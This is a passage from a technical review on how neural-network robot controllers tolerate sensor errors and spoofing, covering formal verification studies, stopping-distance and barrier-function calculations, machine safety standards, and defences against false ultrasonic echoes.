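In *Improving Decision-Making-Process for Robot Navigation Under Uncertainty*, Khedher, Sallami Mziou and Hadji (2021) applied an approximate verifier to the SCITOS data. Their network has the same inputs and outputs as the one Ibn Khedher and Rezzoug attacked, and they also kept 30% of the recording for testing.

For each test sample that the network classified correctly, they defined a box around the 24 readings that contained every combination of errors up to a limit for each sensor. They then used abstract interpretation, which tracks a whole shape through the network layer by layer, much as interval propagation tracks ranges. A sample counted as verified if every point in the final shape gave the original command.

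They also tried adding copies of training samples with random noise. The last column below multiplies the other two, because the verified rate leaves out the samples that the network got wrong:

| Noisy copies added | Correct | Verified, among the correct | Both correct and verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.03% | 96.47% | 82.0% |
| 10% | 90.59% | 96.49% | 87.4% |
| 20% | 92.11% | 95.55% | 88.0% |
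| 50% | 93.03% | 94.09% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 91.50% | 96.06% | 87.9% |

With 50% noisy copies, the verified rate fell by more than two points, but the network made fewer mistakes, so the share of samples that were both correct and verified rose from 82.0% to 87.5%. At nine decisions a second, the remaining 12.5% is about one wrong or unverified decision per second.

Khedher and colleagues combine accuracy and verified rate into an "efficiency" score, the harmonic mean of the two. They write that 50% noisy copies gave the best efficiency, but their table lists 93.56 for 50% and 93.80 for 20%. The share of samples both correct and verified is also highest at 20%, but the difference between 88.0% and 87.5% is only about eight of the roughly 1,640 test samples, so a second training run could easily reverse the order.

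The verifier is approximate, so it can fail to verify a sample even when an attacker cannot change the decision. For the network with 50% noisy copies, the true share of decisions that are both correct and robust lies between 87.5% and the accuracy of 93.03%. An exact verifier, or an attack on the unverified samples, could narrow this range.

The size of the boxes is a bigger problem. Each sensor's limit is the standard deviation of its readings, a measure of how much they vary, but Khedher and colleagues don't give these limits in metres or say which measurements they used. If they used the whole recording, the limits would mostly reflect the shape of the room and would be very wide. That seems unlikely, because boxes that wide would overlap constantly. Two samples with different commands can't both be verified if their boxes overlap, since the controller would have to give both commands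 for the same readings. Verified rates above 94% therefore suggest much narrower boxes. Either way, the results can't be converted into centimetres, and they neither confirm nor refute the 5% figure.

The boxes allow an error in every sensor at once, as the usual attack tests do. A verifier could instead let one sensor report anything up to 5 m and hold the others nearly fixed. Khedher and colleagues did not try this, though they planned to study which sensors disturb the decision most.

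### From one decision to a whole drive

Proofs about single decisions are not well suited to measuring a robot's safety, because a series of small errors can move the robot into positions that no test sample covers.

*Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish, Mata and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that searches for the smallest errors that lead a system to an unsafe state. From a given starting state, the method uses a verifier to find how large an error would make the network choose each alternative command. It then simulates where each command leads and repeats the check there, building a tree of possible futures. It always extends the branch that has needed the smallest error so far.

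The search rates each branch by its largest single error. Suppose one branch leads to a collision with a 3% error at each of two steps, and another with a 5% error at only one step. The search reaches the collision by the 3% branch first. By then it has explored every branch that needs only smaller errors, so no attack below 3% can succeed from that starting state within the allowed number of steps. If the search stops early, it has still proven that the controller withstands errors below the level it reached.

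They tested four simulated systems, each from a range of starting states:

| System | Smallest error found that causes failure, as a share of each input's range |
|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, a landing spacecraft | 0.1% |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance for aircraft | 0.6% |
| Cart Pole, a cart balancing a pole | 1.6% |
| Dubins Rejoin, formation flying | 7.2% |

Krish and colleagues highlight failures at errors below 1% of the range, but only two of the four systems failed at errors that small. A small percentage can also be a large distance. For the aircraft system, 0.6% is about 385 feet, and a collision is defined as coming within 500 feet. For an ultrasonic sensor that reaches 5 m, 1% would be 5 cm.

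The Cart Pole results show that an attack may first succeed at an error well above the true minimum. From starting states with a proven minimum of 1.6%, an attack that trains a second network to choose the errors first succeeded at 1.65%, while two simpler attacks first succeeded at 13.2% and 14.7%. A tester who relied on either simpler attack would have overestimated the controller's tolerance by a factor of eight or nine.

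None of the smallest-error failures came from an error at a single step. In the two aircraft systems, most of them needed errors in over 75% of the steps. However, the method looks for small errors, which favours spreading them over many steps. A brief but much larger error, such as a jammed ultrasonic sensor can produce, might still cause a failure.

For the aircraft collision system, Krish and colleagues also limited the errors to one input at a time. A collision could occur when the direction to the other aircraft was wrong by 1.4% of that input's range, or when the other aircraft's heading was wrong by 2.3%. The distance could be wrong by more than 10% without causing a collision. The same comparison on a wall follower would show which sensors most need protection.

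The method works only if the network chooses from a short list of commands, as the wall follower does, and if the number of possible futures is small enough to search. The Cart Pole search stopped at 15 steps, which would be 1.7 seconds of driving for a robot that makes nine decisions a second. A longer attack might succeed with smaller errors. The results also may not apply to a similar controller. When Krish and colleagues took the errors they had found for formation flying and applied them to a version with continuous controls, the aircraft came closer together but never collided.

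Another approach is to work out every starting position from which the robot could hit something. Sun and colleagues did this for a simulated robot with lidar. They divided the room into regions within which the lidar readings change in a simple way with the robot's position, then checked which regions the network could steer the robot into from each other region. A region is safe if no chain of moves from it leads to an obstacle. The proof assumes a known map, simple equations of motion and exact lidar readings, so it does not apply if an attacker falsifies the readings.

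Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, allow for errors in a robot's estimate of its position. Their simulated rover drives between obstacles at 1 m/s in the dark, and the error in its position estimate can grow by up to 10 cm a second in each direction until the rover turns on its headlights. For each point on a grid of positions, headings and times, they used α,β-CROWN to calculate bounds on the commands the rover's neural network could give under the possible errors. They then worked backwards from the obstacles to find every state from which the worst errors could cause a collision.

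Lin and colleagues tested the planner that the network had learned to imitate by running 10,000 simulations with random errors from each starting state, but these missed many of the unsafe states. In a simpler test with one obstacle, the region that an older verification tool, NNV 2.0, marked as possibly unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the new method's. NNV 2.0 took about 15 minutes, while the new method took under half a minute on a graphics processor.

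The guarantee covers only errors within the assumed bound, which for the rover's position is 0.5 m in each direction after five seconds in the dark. The mirror attack on localization caused average errors of 3.46 m or more. Lin and colleagues also apply the errors to the estimated position rather than to range readings. A wall follower has no position estimate, so it would need a proof that combines their treatment of errors with Sun and colleagues' lidar model.

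### Checking lidar robots that have no map

Amir and colleagues' robot, a small research robot called the TurtleBot 3, is closer to the wall follower. Its network receives seven lidar readings spaced 30 degrees apart, along with the distance and direction of the goal, and chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right. Each of the 780 networks had reached the goal in at least 96% of runs during training.

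The collision checks test whether the network could ever drive the robot forward when an obstacle is close ahead or slightly to one side and the robot has room to turn. Of the 780 networks, 752 failed at least one of the three checks. Amir and colleagues confirmed on a real robot that networks which failed verification behaved badly.

A network that passes withstands some very large errors, because the proof holds for any values above a minimum in the readings that don't point at the obstacle. But the reading that does point at the obstacle has to be right. If an attacker makes that distance too long, the guarantee no longer applies, as with the training rules that Lechner and colleagues tested.

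Three more checks tested whether a robot could turn on the spot forever, either back and forth or in full circles. A full circle takes 12 turns of 30 degrees, so the verifier had to analyse 12 linked decisions. Amir and colleagues made this manageable by matching the turning angle to the spacing of the beams. After each turn, every reading moves to the neighbouring beam and only one new reading appears. Only two of the 780 networks passed all six checks.

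The verifier also measured, to the nearest centimetre, how close an obstacle could be before a network would no longer drive the robot forward. One of the two remaining networks needed twice as much clear space as the other. That difference could determine whether a robot gets through a narrow corridor.

*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs* measures how often a simulated TurtleBot 4 collides when it starts near inputs that the verifier has marked as unsafe. Five of the networks that steer the robot collided in only 1 to 2% of ordinary test runs, but in 17 to 23% of runs that started near these inputs. When four of the networks started near the unsafe inputs of the fifth, they collided in only 1 to 3% of runs, so the weak spots belong to the individual network and are not simply difficult places to start.

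This makes the attacker's job somewhat harder, because a substitute network trained by the attacker may have weak spots that the target doesn't share, although altered images often fool several networks. It also means that a proof for one network doesn't cover another with the same design and training data. On a simpler grid task, the unsafe regions moved noticeably within 20 rounds of training, so anyone who retrains a robot has to verify it again.

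Larger networks had more unsafe inputs. In the robot task, the average unsafe share of the input range rose from 1.69% for networks with two layers of 32 units to 4.59% for those with six layers of 256. The results varied a lot between networks of the same size, but they give some reason to prefer a small network when the task doesn't need a large one.

A verifier proves that a controller withstands sensor error only if it checks a whole range of readings. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied Marabou, the verifier that Amir and colleagues had used, to a network that parks a simulated car using 61 lidar readings. The network made no dangerous manoeuvres in three recorded situations. They then added random noise and ran 1,000 checks at each noise level, and at one level the network made a dangerous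 manoeuvre in 11% of the checks. Each check covered a single fixed set of readings, so even a perfect result would not have been a proof. At higher noise levels the car often stayed still, like the idling robots in Wisniewski and colleagues' maze.

### How much a verifier can handle

Network size is no longer the main obstacle to verifying a simple wall follower. A network with 24 inputs, two layers of 64 ReLUs and four outputs has about 6,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The aircraft collision networks, a standard test for verifiers, have 13,000. The 2026 competition's test networks have up to 138 million, although the tools could not necessarily solve them all. Eleven teams entered that year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's contest, which had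 eight. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem".

Analysis time depends on a network's depth as well as its size. Sun and colleagues needed 43 seconds to analyse a network with 102 ReLUs in one layer, and 293 seconds when the same number were spread over two. Those times were for a single region of the room, and a lidar with 298 beams divided one simple room into more than 142,000 regions.

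Checking several linked decisions takes much longer than checking one. For Amir and colleagues' networks, which have fewer than 500 parameters each, the verifier usually checked a single decision within seconds and two linked decisions within minutes. Twelve linked decisions usually took hours, and about 29% of those checks reached the 12-hour limit. At nine decisions a second, 12 decisions cover only 1.3 seconds. Tools have improved since 2022, and the competition's new standard format can describe problems that involve several uses of a network, which the old format could not.

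Controllers that use camera images remain difficult to verify because each image gives them thousands of inputs. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) describes small controllers that use position and speed as relatively straightforward to verify, but notes that few studies handle camera images directly. Khedher, Awadid and colleagues, in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems* (2024), recommend trying a proof first, using attacks where a proof is not feasible, and strengthening the network if the attacks succeed. Testing with attacks gives weaker evidence than a proof, for the reasons above, but it is often the only option for a large network.

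A proof can be slightly wrong about how the controller behaves on the robot's computer. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but processors round their results, so a decision very close to the border can differ between machines. The 2026 competition therefore ran every counterexample on a fixed version of the software and put those that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate category. For a robot, a simple precaution is to require the chosen command's score to exceed the others by a small margin throughout the range.

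## Turning a tolerance into distance and speed

Attack tests and proofs give a network's tolerance as a number such as 0.05. Someone deciding whether a robot may drive down a hospital corridor needs to know how many centimetres that is, and how fast the robot can go before an error of that size causes a collision. The distance in centimetres depends on how the software prepares the readings, while the maximum speed depends on the robot's brakes, its delays and the distance at which it reacts.

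### What 0.05 means in centimetres

Developers usually rescale sensor readings before training a network, because training tends to go better when all the inputs have similar sizes. The same ε can then stand for quite different distances:

| Inputs to the network | Distance for an ε of 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Raw readings in metres | 5 cm |
| 0 to 5 m, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 25 cm |
| 0.34 to 5 m (the range of the SCITOS data), rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 23 cm |
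| 0 to 5 m, rescaled to run from −1 to 1 | 12.5 cm |
| Standardized readings | 0.05 standard deviations |

The software standardizes each reading by subtracting that sensor's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so an ε of 0.05 is a different distance for each sensor. If a sensor mostly faces open space and its readings have a standard deviation of 1.2 m, this ε allows an error of 6 cm. If another sensor always faces the nearby wall and its readings have a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the same ε allows an error of 1.5 cm. A test on standardized inputs may therefore make the smallest changes to the readings that a wall follower relies on most.

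Ibn Khedher and Rezzoug do not give the scale of their inputs, so the tolerance of about 5% for the wall-following network could be any of these distances. Inputs that run from 0 to 1 would explain why they call an ε of 0.05 "5%" and end the test at an ε of exactly 1. But their training noise has a variance of 1, which would overwhelm inputs on that scale and fits standardized readings better. A tester with access to the software can find the scale by reading the code that prepares the inputs or by recording the smallest and largest values that reach the network.

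The attack that produced the 5% figure adds or subtracts the same amount at every distance, so the error is not 5% of each reading. If that amount is 25 cm, it is 5% of a 5 m reading but 42% of a 60 cm one. Taking 5% of the measured distance would give an error of only 3 cm for a wall 60 cm away.

### How much over-reading a stopping robot can absorb

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall at speed *v* and calls for a stop at the first reading at or below a reaction distance *R*. If its readings are too long by *e*, it does not react until the true distance has fallen to R − e. It may pass that point just after taking a reading, and at *f* readings a second it then travels up to v/f before the next one. It moves another v × t during its reaction time *t*, and v²/2a while it brakes at a constant deceleration *a*. At worst, the safety margin, the distance left when it stands still, is

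margin = R − (v × t + v²/2a) − v/f − e

where the part in brackets is the stopping distance.

Suppose a robot approaches a wall at 0.5 m/s, with a reaction distance of 0.60 m, a reaction time of 0.2 s, braking at 1 m/s² and nine sensor readings a second. The robot moves 10 cm while it reacts and 12.5 cm while it brakes, so its stopping distance is 22.5 cm. It can travel another 5.6 cm between readings. That leaves about 32 cm, which is the largest over-reading that would still let the robot stop without hitting the wall. An over-reading of 5 cm would leave a margin of 27 cm, and one of 25 cm would leave 7 cm.

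The allowance shrinks quickly as the robot speeds up, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Travel between readings | Largest safe over-reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 10.5 cm | 3.3 cm | 46 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 22.5 cm | 5.6 cm | 32 cm |
| 0.7 m/s | 38.5 cm | 7.8 cm | 14 cm |
| 0.8 m/s | 48 cm | 8.9 cm | 3 cm |
| 1.0 m/s | 70 cm | 11.1 cm | None |

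At 1 m/s the robot needs up to 81 cm to stop, so it can hit the wall even when every reading is correct. To drive that fast and still tolerate an error of 25 cm, it would have to react at 1.06 m.

Setting the margin to zero and solving for *v* gives the highest safe speed for a given error:

v_max = a × (√(T² + 2(R − e)/a) − T)

Here *T* is the reaction time plus the time between readings, about 0.31 s in the example. The speed limit is about 0.83 m/s with true readings, 0.78 m/s with an error of 5 cm and 0.58 m/s with an error of 25 cm. If the robot's tolerance were the error to plan for, reading 0.05 as a share of a 5 m range (25 cm) rather than as metres (5 cm) would lower its speed limit by about a quarter.

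The other quantities have to be worst-case values too. If a wet floor halves the braking deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the largest safe over-reading at 0.5 m/s falls from 32 to 19 cm, so an error of 25 cm causes a collision. Mounting the sensor 5 cm behind the front bumper reduces the safe over-reading by another 5 cm.

Some designers already include sensor error in this kind of calculation. *AnyUser* (2026), which describes household robots that follow sketched instructions, uses a speed of 0.30 m/s, braking at 0.60 m/s², a delay of 0.10 s and an allowance of 10 cm for sensor error. It gives the total as about 25 cm, although the terms add up to 20.5 cm, and rounds up to 30 cm for obstacle checks. The 10 cm is meant to cover noise and missed reflections from shiny or dark surfaces. That seems reasonable for noise, but a missed reflection can hide an obstacle completely and make the error far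 larger than 10 cm.

### Errors that no margin covers

An ultrasonic sensor that loses the echo from a wall 60 cm away may report 5 m. This over-reading of 4.4 m is about 14 times what the robot in the example can tolerate.

Driving more slowly would not solve this, because even at very low speed the robot can tolerate an over-reading no larger than its reaction distance, which is 60 cm here. A longer reaction distance would not solve it either. If every reading is 5 m, the robot stops only if its reaction distance is at least 5 m, but then it also stops whenever the space ahead really is empty.

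Other physical attacks exceed the limit by less. The foam-wrapped bottle caused an over-reading of up to 71 cm, which is more than the reaction distance. Ordinary errors are much smaller. Freezing air, for example, adds about 2 cm to a reading at 60 cm. A margin of a few tens of centimetres therefore covers much of the accidental error but very little of what an attacker can do.

However, the 32 cm margin lets the robot lose the echo completely for five readings in a row, a little over half a second, and still stop before the wall. If the echo stays lost for longer, the robot has to detect that the reading is false.

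### Why a tolerance is not a margin

Even if the wall-following network's 5% tolerance means 25 cm, we can't compare it directly with the robot's 32 cm margin, because the tolerance concerns the network's output and the margin concerns where the robot stops. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that the robot is safe from a 25 cm error, or that the network withstands most of what the robot can absorb.

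The error that changes a robot's decision can differ greatly from the error that makes it unsafe. At a reading of 59 cm, the stop rule calls for a stop, and an over-reading of 2 cm changes the decision to "keep driving". If the decision must stay the same, the rule tolerates only about a centimetre of error at that point, yet the robot can safely absorb 32 cm. Conversely, a network that always outputs "forward" never changes its decision, so its tolerance is unlimited by this standard, but the robot will hit any wall in its path. A useful test therefore checks whether every command the network could give within the allowed error is safe, not just whether the command stays the same.

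Ibn Khedher and Rezzoug write that an expert has to decide how strong an attack the model should withstand. The expert can get that number from the margin calculation. For the example robot at 0.5 m/s, the tester would look for any over-reading of up to 32 cm that makes the network take an action that a correct stop or turn could not undo.

The 5% also describes average accuracy, which a short run of wrong decisions barely changes. On the roughly 1,640 test samples, eight more wrong decisions would lower accuracy by half a percentage point, which would hardly be visible on a graph. If those eight came in a row, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 44 cm on wrong commands.

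The size of the errors and the number of readings they affect also matter. If all 24 readings had equal weight in a decision, a tolerance of 25 cm in every reading would also cover a 6 m error in a single reading, which is more than the error from one lost echo. A tolerance of 5 cm would cover only 1.2 m. A jamming source straight ahead could cause five lost echoes at once, with a total error of 22 m, which exceeds both limits. This conversion fails for a real network, so a tester has to try the false 5 m reading directly.

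Errors can build up from one decision to the next. To account for this, Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (2021), first calculate how wrong a system's estimate of its own state can become when its inputs are wrong by a given amount. They then work out every state the system could reach over the next several moves if the estimate is wrong by up to that much each time.

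For a robot that tries to keep a fixed distance from a wall, a simple version of the second step is

x_next = (1 − g) × x + g × e + w

where *x* is how far the robot has drifted towards the wall, *g* is the share of the measured deviation that it corrects at each step, *e* is the over-reading and *w* is an outside disturbance such as wheel slip. Suppose the robot corrects 5% of the deviation at each step and its readings are 25 cm too long. It moves 1.25 cm towards the wall at the first step, has drifted about 9 cm after one second and 19 cm after three, and ends up 25 cm too close. If slipping wheels add 2.5 mm at each step, the drift approaches 30 cm, which is the whole gap for the patrol robot that follows a wall at that distance. No single step moves the robot more than 1.5 cm, so a test of individual decisions could easily miss the danger.

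The same calculation can also work backwards from the distance to the wall to find the largest safe sensor error. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest first finding the largest error in the estimated state that the controller can tolerate, then reducing the input error until the error in the network's estimate stays within that limit. In the wall example with slipping wheels, the largest safe error is an over-reading of just under 25 cm. The researchers did not carry out the full analysis on a single system, which they attribute to a lack of suitable examples and the amount of computation required. Instead, one case study bounds the errors of a small network that tells odd handwritten digits from even ones, and another checks a controller under given errors.

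### Barrier functions that allow for measurement error

A stop rule acts at one fixed distance. A robot can also limit its speed continuously, so that it slows down as it gets closer to an obstacle. Control engineers often do this with a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. For a robot facing a wall, *h* could be its distance *d* from the wall minus a 10 cm gap that it must always keep. The rule is that *h* may shrink only in proportion to its own size:

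rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

with a constant α that the designer chooses. Driving forward at speed *v* shrinks *h* at the rate *v*, so the rule becomes a speed limit:

v ≤ α × (d − 0.10)

If α is 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 60 cm from the wall and up to 0.2 m/s at 30 cm, and it must stop at 10 cm. A safety filter compares each command from the main controller with this limit and replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. The main controller can be an unverified neural network, because the guarantee comes from the filter.

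The guarantee fails if the measured distance is wrong. If readings are 25 cm too long, the sensor reads 25 cm when the robot touches the wall, and the filter still allows a speed of 0.15 m/s.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, make the rule stricter, so that it holds for every true state that could lie behind the estimate:

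L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂) × u − ε × (c₁ + c₂ × ‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

Here x̂ is the estimated state and *u* is the command. The first term is the rate at which *h* would change without a command, and the second is the change the command causes. ε is the largest possible error in the estimated state, not in each input of a network. The constants c₁ and c₂ limit how much the terms of the rule can differ between neighbouring states, and ‖u‖ is the size of the command. If ε is zero, only the ordinary rule remains.

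For the robot facing the wall, c₁ equals α and c₂ is zero, so the condition reduces to

v ≤ α × (reading − 0.10 − ε)

With an ε of 25 cm, the robot may drive no faster than 0.25 m/s at a reading of 60 cm, and it stops at a reading of 35 cm. Its true distance could then be anything from 10 cm, which is exactly the required gap, to 60 cm, which means it has stopped half a metre too early. In a crowded corridor, stopping this early could happen repeatedly and keep the robot from getting through.

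This simple version assumes the robot can change its speed instantly. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) extended the method to a two-wheeled Segway, which can't do this and has to stay balanced while it brakes. Their filter predicts what a known backup manoeuvre would do over the next second, and accepts a command only if that manoeuvre would still keep the Segway safe after the command.

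They drove the Segway at 1 m/s towards a limit 2 m from its starting area, estimating its position with an onboard camera and using an error bound of 0.4 m. With an ordinary barrier filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit, but the true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the measurement-robust filter, both positions stayed within the limit. This shows that the method can work on real hardware with actual sensor error. However, the error came from ordinary drift in the camera's estimate, and the researchers chose the bound after comparing that estimate with a motion-capture system, so neither the error nor the bound shows how large an error an attacker could cause.

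The proof depends on several assumptions, and an attacker can violate some of them. One assumption is that the bound holds at every state. Dean and colleagues point out that analyses of machine learning usually give the average error, which can be low even when the error at the worst state is large.

They also assume that the error depends only on the state, so that the same position always gives the same error. That fits a badly calibrated camera much better than an attacker, who can change the error from one moment to the next. The simple speed limit above does not need this assumption because it keeps the robot safe for any error within the bound, however quickly the error changes.

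The assumption that sensor error stays within ε is harder to drop. If a jammed sensor reports 5 m, the filter with an ε of 25 cm allows the robot to drive at up to 4.65 m/s, which is effectively no limit for an indoor robot. If the designer raises ε to 4.9 m to cover such an error, the filter never lets the robot move forward.

There must also be a command that satisfies the stricter condition. Dean and colleagues derive the largest error for which such a command is certain to exist at each state, so a designer can see where the sensor has to be most accurate. When no such command exists, engineers often let the software violate the condition slightly so that it can always return a command, but this weakens the guarantee. In one simulation by Dean and colleagues, a camera-based estimate was wrong by up to 0.201, although the filter allowed for only 0.2. The simulated Segway stayed safe, but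 the proof did not strictly cover that run.

The version of the method in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) keeps the system within the original safe region when errors in the estimate are small. When errors exceed the bound, it guarantees only that the system stays within an enlarged region. For the robot at the wall, that could mean using up some of the 10 cm gap. Stronger settings improve the guarantee, but if they are too high, tiny changes in the estimate cause wild swings in the commands.

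### Separation distances in safety standards

Machine safety standards turn sensor performance into distance in much the same way, except that they also allow for the movement of people. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), better known as ISO 13855, covers the position of light curtains, laser scanners and other safeguards. It defines the separation distance as the minimum distance between the safeguard and the danger that prevents a person from reaching the danger before it stops. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, an overview by a maker of safety equipment, gives the basic formula:

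S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

*K* is the speed at which a person approaches, normally 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching arm. *T* is the time from detection until the machine is safe. D_DS is the distance someone can reach past the safeguard before it responds, and *Z* is the extra distance added for measurement error and other effects.

The 2024 edition added a formula for mobile machines that can meet people from any direction. It includes another term, S_M, for the distance the machine itself travels. For a robot that does not speed up after detection, this is

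S_M = v × T − (a/2) × t_b²

where t_b is the braking time. The example robot moving at 0.5 m/s reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes for 0.5, so *T* is 0.7 seconds and S_M is 22.5 cm, the same as the stopping distance calculated above. But a person walking towards the robot covers 1.12 m in those 0.7 seconds. The required distance is therefore about 1.35 m even before adding the reaching distance and the supplements, more than twice the 60 cm that was enough for a wall.

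DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German accident insurers' association, works through a complete example for a sensor mounted above an industrial robot. With a total response time of 0.3 seconds, it adds these distances:

| Part of the separation distance | Distance |
|---|---|
| Walking person, 1.6 m/s for 0.3 s | 480 mm |
| Reach of a forearm and hand | 388 mm |
| Uncertainty in the person's measured position | 50 mm |
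| Smallest object the sensor reliably detects | 55 mm |
| Total | 973 mm |

If the sensor can reliably detect only objects of 70 mm or more, the calculation has to allow for a whole outstretched arm, and the total rises to 1,450 mm. In this example, a sensor that is 15 mm coarser adds almost half a metre, much more than the error in the measured distance adds.

DGUV says *Z* can include errors in the measured positions of the person and the machine, false distances caused by a strong reflector near the sensor, too little ground clearance under a moving machine, weakened brakes, and the size of the smallest object the sensor detects. The standard's definition of response time also mentions tolerances for measurement uncertainty and conditions such as friction. All of these are faults or limits of the equipment and its surroundings.

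For robots in factories, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second part of ISO 10218, puts the calculation of separation distance in a mandatory annex. The 2025 edition absorbed most of the requirements of an older specification for people and robots sharing a workspace, ISO/TS 15066. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives the older document's formula:

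S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first three terms are how far the person moves, how far the robot moves while reacting and how far it moves while stopping. *C* allows for a hand or arm that gets close before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot. For a slow robot arm working beside someone's hands, that study calculates a distance of about 35 cm, and each uncertainty accounts for only 2 cm of it.

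Instead of stopping at a fixed distance, a robot arm can adjust its speed to the distance it measures. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual formula for the highest speed at a measured distance *d*:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a × t)² + 2a × (d − C)) − a × t − v_h

In the tests, the person's speed *v_h* was 1.6 m/s, the robot's braking *a* was 2.5 m/s², its reaction time *t* was 0.15 s, and *C*, the distance that must always remain, was 25 cm. When someone is 1 m away, the formula allows the arm to move towards them at 0.56 m/s. If the sensor overstates this distance by up to 25 cm, the error only uses up the required gap. If it reports 1.5 m, the formula allows 1.02 m/s, and the arm can hit the person if both keep approaching. If it reports 5 m, the limit rises to almost 3.2 m/s. Under a rule like this,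 a false reading that hides a person also raises the robot's speed limit.

Larger allowances would make robots that follow such rules very slow. In a 15,000-second simulation, a controller that followed the usual speed limit ran at 15% of its planned speed on average and completed 41 laps of its task. A version with a barrier function that predicted the smallest distance during braking completed 994 laps, though it strayed from its planned path. Parma and colleagues achieved this by using measured acceleration as well to predict the person's movement more precisely. In industrial robots, then, there is often pressure to reduce allowances and trust the sensors more.

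### Accidental error and deliberate attack

These standards consider people who get around a safeguard. ISO 13855 has detailed rules about reaching over, under, around or through a detection zone, and DGUV discusses workers who cut across one to save time. In these cases, the sensor misses people because of where they are. None of the headings in ISO 13855 concerns a false signal that makes a working sensor report the wrong distance, and none of the supplements DGUV lists allows for such a signal.

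The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added a clause on cybersecurity. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the first part of the standard requires manufacturers to assess cyber threats. If a threat could create a safety risk, they must secure the communication interfaces, authenticate users and encrypt connections. Another new clause covers data that arrive late or corrupted, or that imitate a genuine safety message. A thorough assessor could list false echoes among the threats, but the measures in the cybersecurity clause would not stop them, because the sensor would send the wrong distance over a connection that may itself be secure.

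Adding the attacker's error to *Z* would not work either. Replacing the 50 mm for position uncertainty in DGUV's example with 4.4 m, the error from a lost ultrasonic echo, would increase the separation distance from 0.97 m to about 5.3 m. An ultrasonic sensor with a range of 5 m could not detect a person that far away.

Compliance with ISO 13855 is therefore good evidence that a robot stops in time when its sensors work within their stated accuracy, but not that it does so under attack. Even without an attack, this evidence is limited, because the standard covers people aged 14 and over who walk or reach, and leaves out running, jumping and falling. ISO 10218 applies only to industrial workplaces from which the public is excluded, and Hartmann and colleagues list medical robots and service robots that deal with the public among its exclusions. A delivery cart in a hospital corridor, where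 a child may run out from a doorway, falls outside ISO 10218, and the walking speed in ISO 13855 may be too low for that setting.

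## Choosing protections and checking them on the whole robot

A safety margin can't cover an obstacle that disappears from the readings altogether, so the robot also needs a way to detect a false reading or to stay safe despite it. Most protections work against one cause of error and do nothing about another. A sensible way to choose is to start from the false readings that somebody could plausibly cause where the robot works:

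| False reading | Protections that can help | Protections that don't help |
|---|---|---|
| False echo timed in advance | Random pulse timing, checks on the received sound | A filter that removes only brief errors |
| Steady tone that shortens distances | Noise measurement, comparison with the robot's movement | Random pulse timing |
| Jamming that hides an obstacle | Noise measurement, a different kind of sensor | More sensors of the same kind |
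| Tape over a sensor | A start-up test against an object at a known distance | Checks on whether an echo is genuine |
| Obstacle that absorbs sound | A different kind of sensor, a contact bumper | More ultrasonic sensors |
| False position from lidar | Comparison with wheel and motion sensors | A second program that uses the same lidar |
| Radio interference in a sensor's circuit | An interference detector | Random pulse timing |

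### Unpredictable pulses and silences

An attacker who can predict a sensor's next pulse can time a false echo to match it. Lou and colleagues made the pulses unpredictable by randomly varying the gap between them from 100 to 300 milliseconds. This doesn't affect true distance readings, because the sensor still times each echo from the pulse that produced it. In a bench test, an attacker who kept to the sensor's average rhythm succeeded only 29% of the time. Attackers who sent pulses much faster still succeeded every time, but their false distances had a standard deviation of 0.5 m or more.

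The longer gaps between readings reduce the safety margin. The example robot, which reacts 60 cm from a wall and drives at 0.5 m/s, can travel 15 cm in a 300-millisecond gap, compared with 5.6 cm when it takes nine readings a second. This reduces the largest over-reading it can tolerate from 32 cm to about 22 cm.

Random timing probably doesn't help against the steady tone that Gluck and colleagues used, because the false echo follows the sensor's pulse no matter when the sensor sends it. They suggest changing the sensor's frequency at random instead. But this requires a much more complex sensor, and an attacker can respond by transmitting on several frequencies at once.

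Another approach is to stop transmitting and listen. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, switch the transmitter off at random moments. An ordinary object only reflects what reaches it, so a signal that arrives during the silence must come from somewhere else. An attacker who notices the silence may stop too, but the attacker's hardware needs time to fade. The sensor's own signal also fades slowly. In one example, the attacker's signal took 2 milliseconds to disappear and the sensor's took 35. The method therefore predicts the fading signal ŷ from a model of the sensor and compares it with the measured signal *y* over *T* samples:

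g = (1/T) × Σ (y − ŷ)²

If *g* is higher than the sensor's normal noise can explain, the system raises an alarm.

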